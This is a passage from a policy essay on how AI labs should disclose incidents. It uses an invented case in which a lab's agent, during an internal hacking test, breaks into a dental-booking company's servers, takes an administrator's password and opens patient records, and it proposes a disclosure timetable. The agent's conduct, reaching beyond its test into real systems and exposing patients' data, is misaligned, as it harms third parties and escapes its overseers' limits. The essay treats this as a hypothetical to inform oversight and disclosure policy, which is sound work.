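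A regulator also has to read whatever it receives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, advises weighing the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. This is a reason not to demand a full report on every near miss. But small failures can reveal a pattern, so a lab could send the regulator a monthly list of near misses, with a line or two on each. The regulator could then ask for more detail.

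### A timetable for an invented incident

The following incident is invented. On a Monday, staff at a lab discover that an agent in an internal hacking test got into another company's servers ten days earlier. The company handles bookings for 40 dental clinics and has not noticed the break-in. The agent used an unknown flaw in scheduling software that about 300 other organisations also run. It took an administrator's password and opened a file of patients' names and phone numbers. The lab's staff at first think the file contained 200 names, but it contained 2,000. An engineer had warned about the test the day before the break-in, and a manager let it continue.

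The table gives one reasonable timetable, counted from when the lab discovers the incident. It is a judgement about what the lab owes, and legal deadlines may be shorter or longer.

| Deadline | Who | What the lab should disclose | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Booking company | When and how the agent got in, which password to change, what is still uncertain, and whom to call | Only the company can secure its own servers |
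| 24 hours | Software maker | Technical details of the flaw | Its fix will protect the other 300 organisations |
| 24 hours | Regulator | That the break-in happened, its likely scale, and whom the lab has told | It can help reach the victims and tell the lab to preserve evidence |
| 24 hours | Researchers | Nothing yet | Few could help, and any of them might leak the flaw |
| 24 hours | Public | Nothing yet, unless people are in danger | The victim needs time to secure its servers |
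| 14 days | Booking company | The corrected figure of 2,000 names, and a log of the agent's actions | It has to warn patients, and can check the log against its own records |
| 14 days | Regulator | A timeline, including the engineer's warning and the manager's decision | It needs to judge whether the lab's other tests are safe |
| 14 days | Researchers | How the agent behaved, in confidence and without the flaw or patient data | They can check whether other models do the same |
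| 14 days | Public | That the break-in happened, when, what kind of organisation and data it involved, and what is still unknown | Other labs and possible victims can start checking their own records |
| 6 months | Booking company | The causes, and what the lab has changed | It may want compensation, or assurance that this won't happen again |
| 6 months | Regulator | An unredacted final report, with the lab's total incidents and agent runs | It can compare labs |
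| 6 months | Researchers | Transcripts on a secure computer, without personal data | They can test the lab's explanation |
| 6 months | Public | The causes, including the manager's decision; a technical summary if the flaw is fixed; the lab's incident rate | Voters can judge whether the rules are strict enough |

The first notice should be short. Consultations for *FLARE-AI* (2026), a system for reporting flaws in AI, found that people who submit reports want few compulsory questions, while people who receive reports need detail to decide what to do. The lab can satisfy both by sending a few facts on the first day and the rest later. It should call the figure of 200 an estimate, so that the booking company doesn't tell 1,800 patients that they are safe.

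Defenders of fuller disclosure would change the public entries most. They might want a brief announcement within two or three days, like Project Zero's, because a lab that waits two weeks has time to shape the story. They would also want the lab to publish the transcripts after removing personal data, and to treat a failed attempt much like a successful one. The early announcement seems reasonable once the booking company has changed the password, provided the lab doesn't identify the scheduling software. Publishing the transcripts is riskier, because they might show attackers how to repeat the break-in at any organisation that hasn't installed the fix.

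Defenders of narrower disclosure would keep most of the first day's entries but might give the public only yearly totals. They would send the account of the manager's decision only to the regulator, arguing that staff speak more freely in private and that the public can't do much with the details. A follower of Kolt and colleagues would share the incident with other labs within days but could leave the public entries blank. Someone following *Beyond Predictable Paths* might publish "health sector, 1,000 to 10,000 records" without describing what happened.

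The two sides disagree most about whether the public should learn of the manager's decision, and the answer depends on the regulator. Keeping the decision confidential is defensible if the regulator can search the lab's records, has staff who understand them, and publishes its own conclusions. Few countries had such a regulator in 2026. Without one, a confidential account might have no consequences, so the case for publishing the decision is much stronger. The lab can still identify the manager by role instead of name, since voters need to know how the company makes decisions, not whom to blame.

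By this timetable, Anthropic's first notices in July were two days late, but it published before the deadline. Google missed the publication deadline by at least a month. OpenAI met the first two public deadlines for the Hugging Face attack and would have until January 20, 2027 to explain its managers' decisions.
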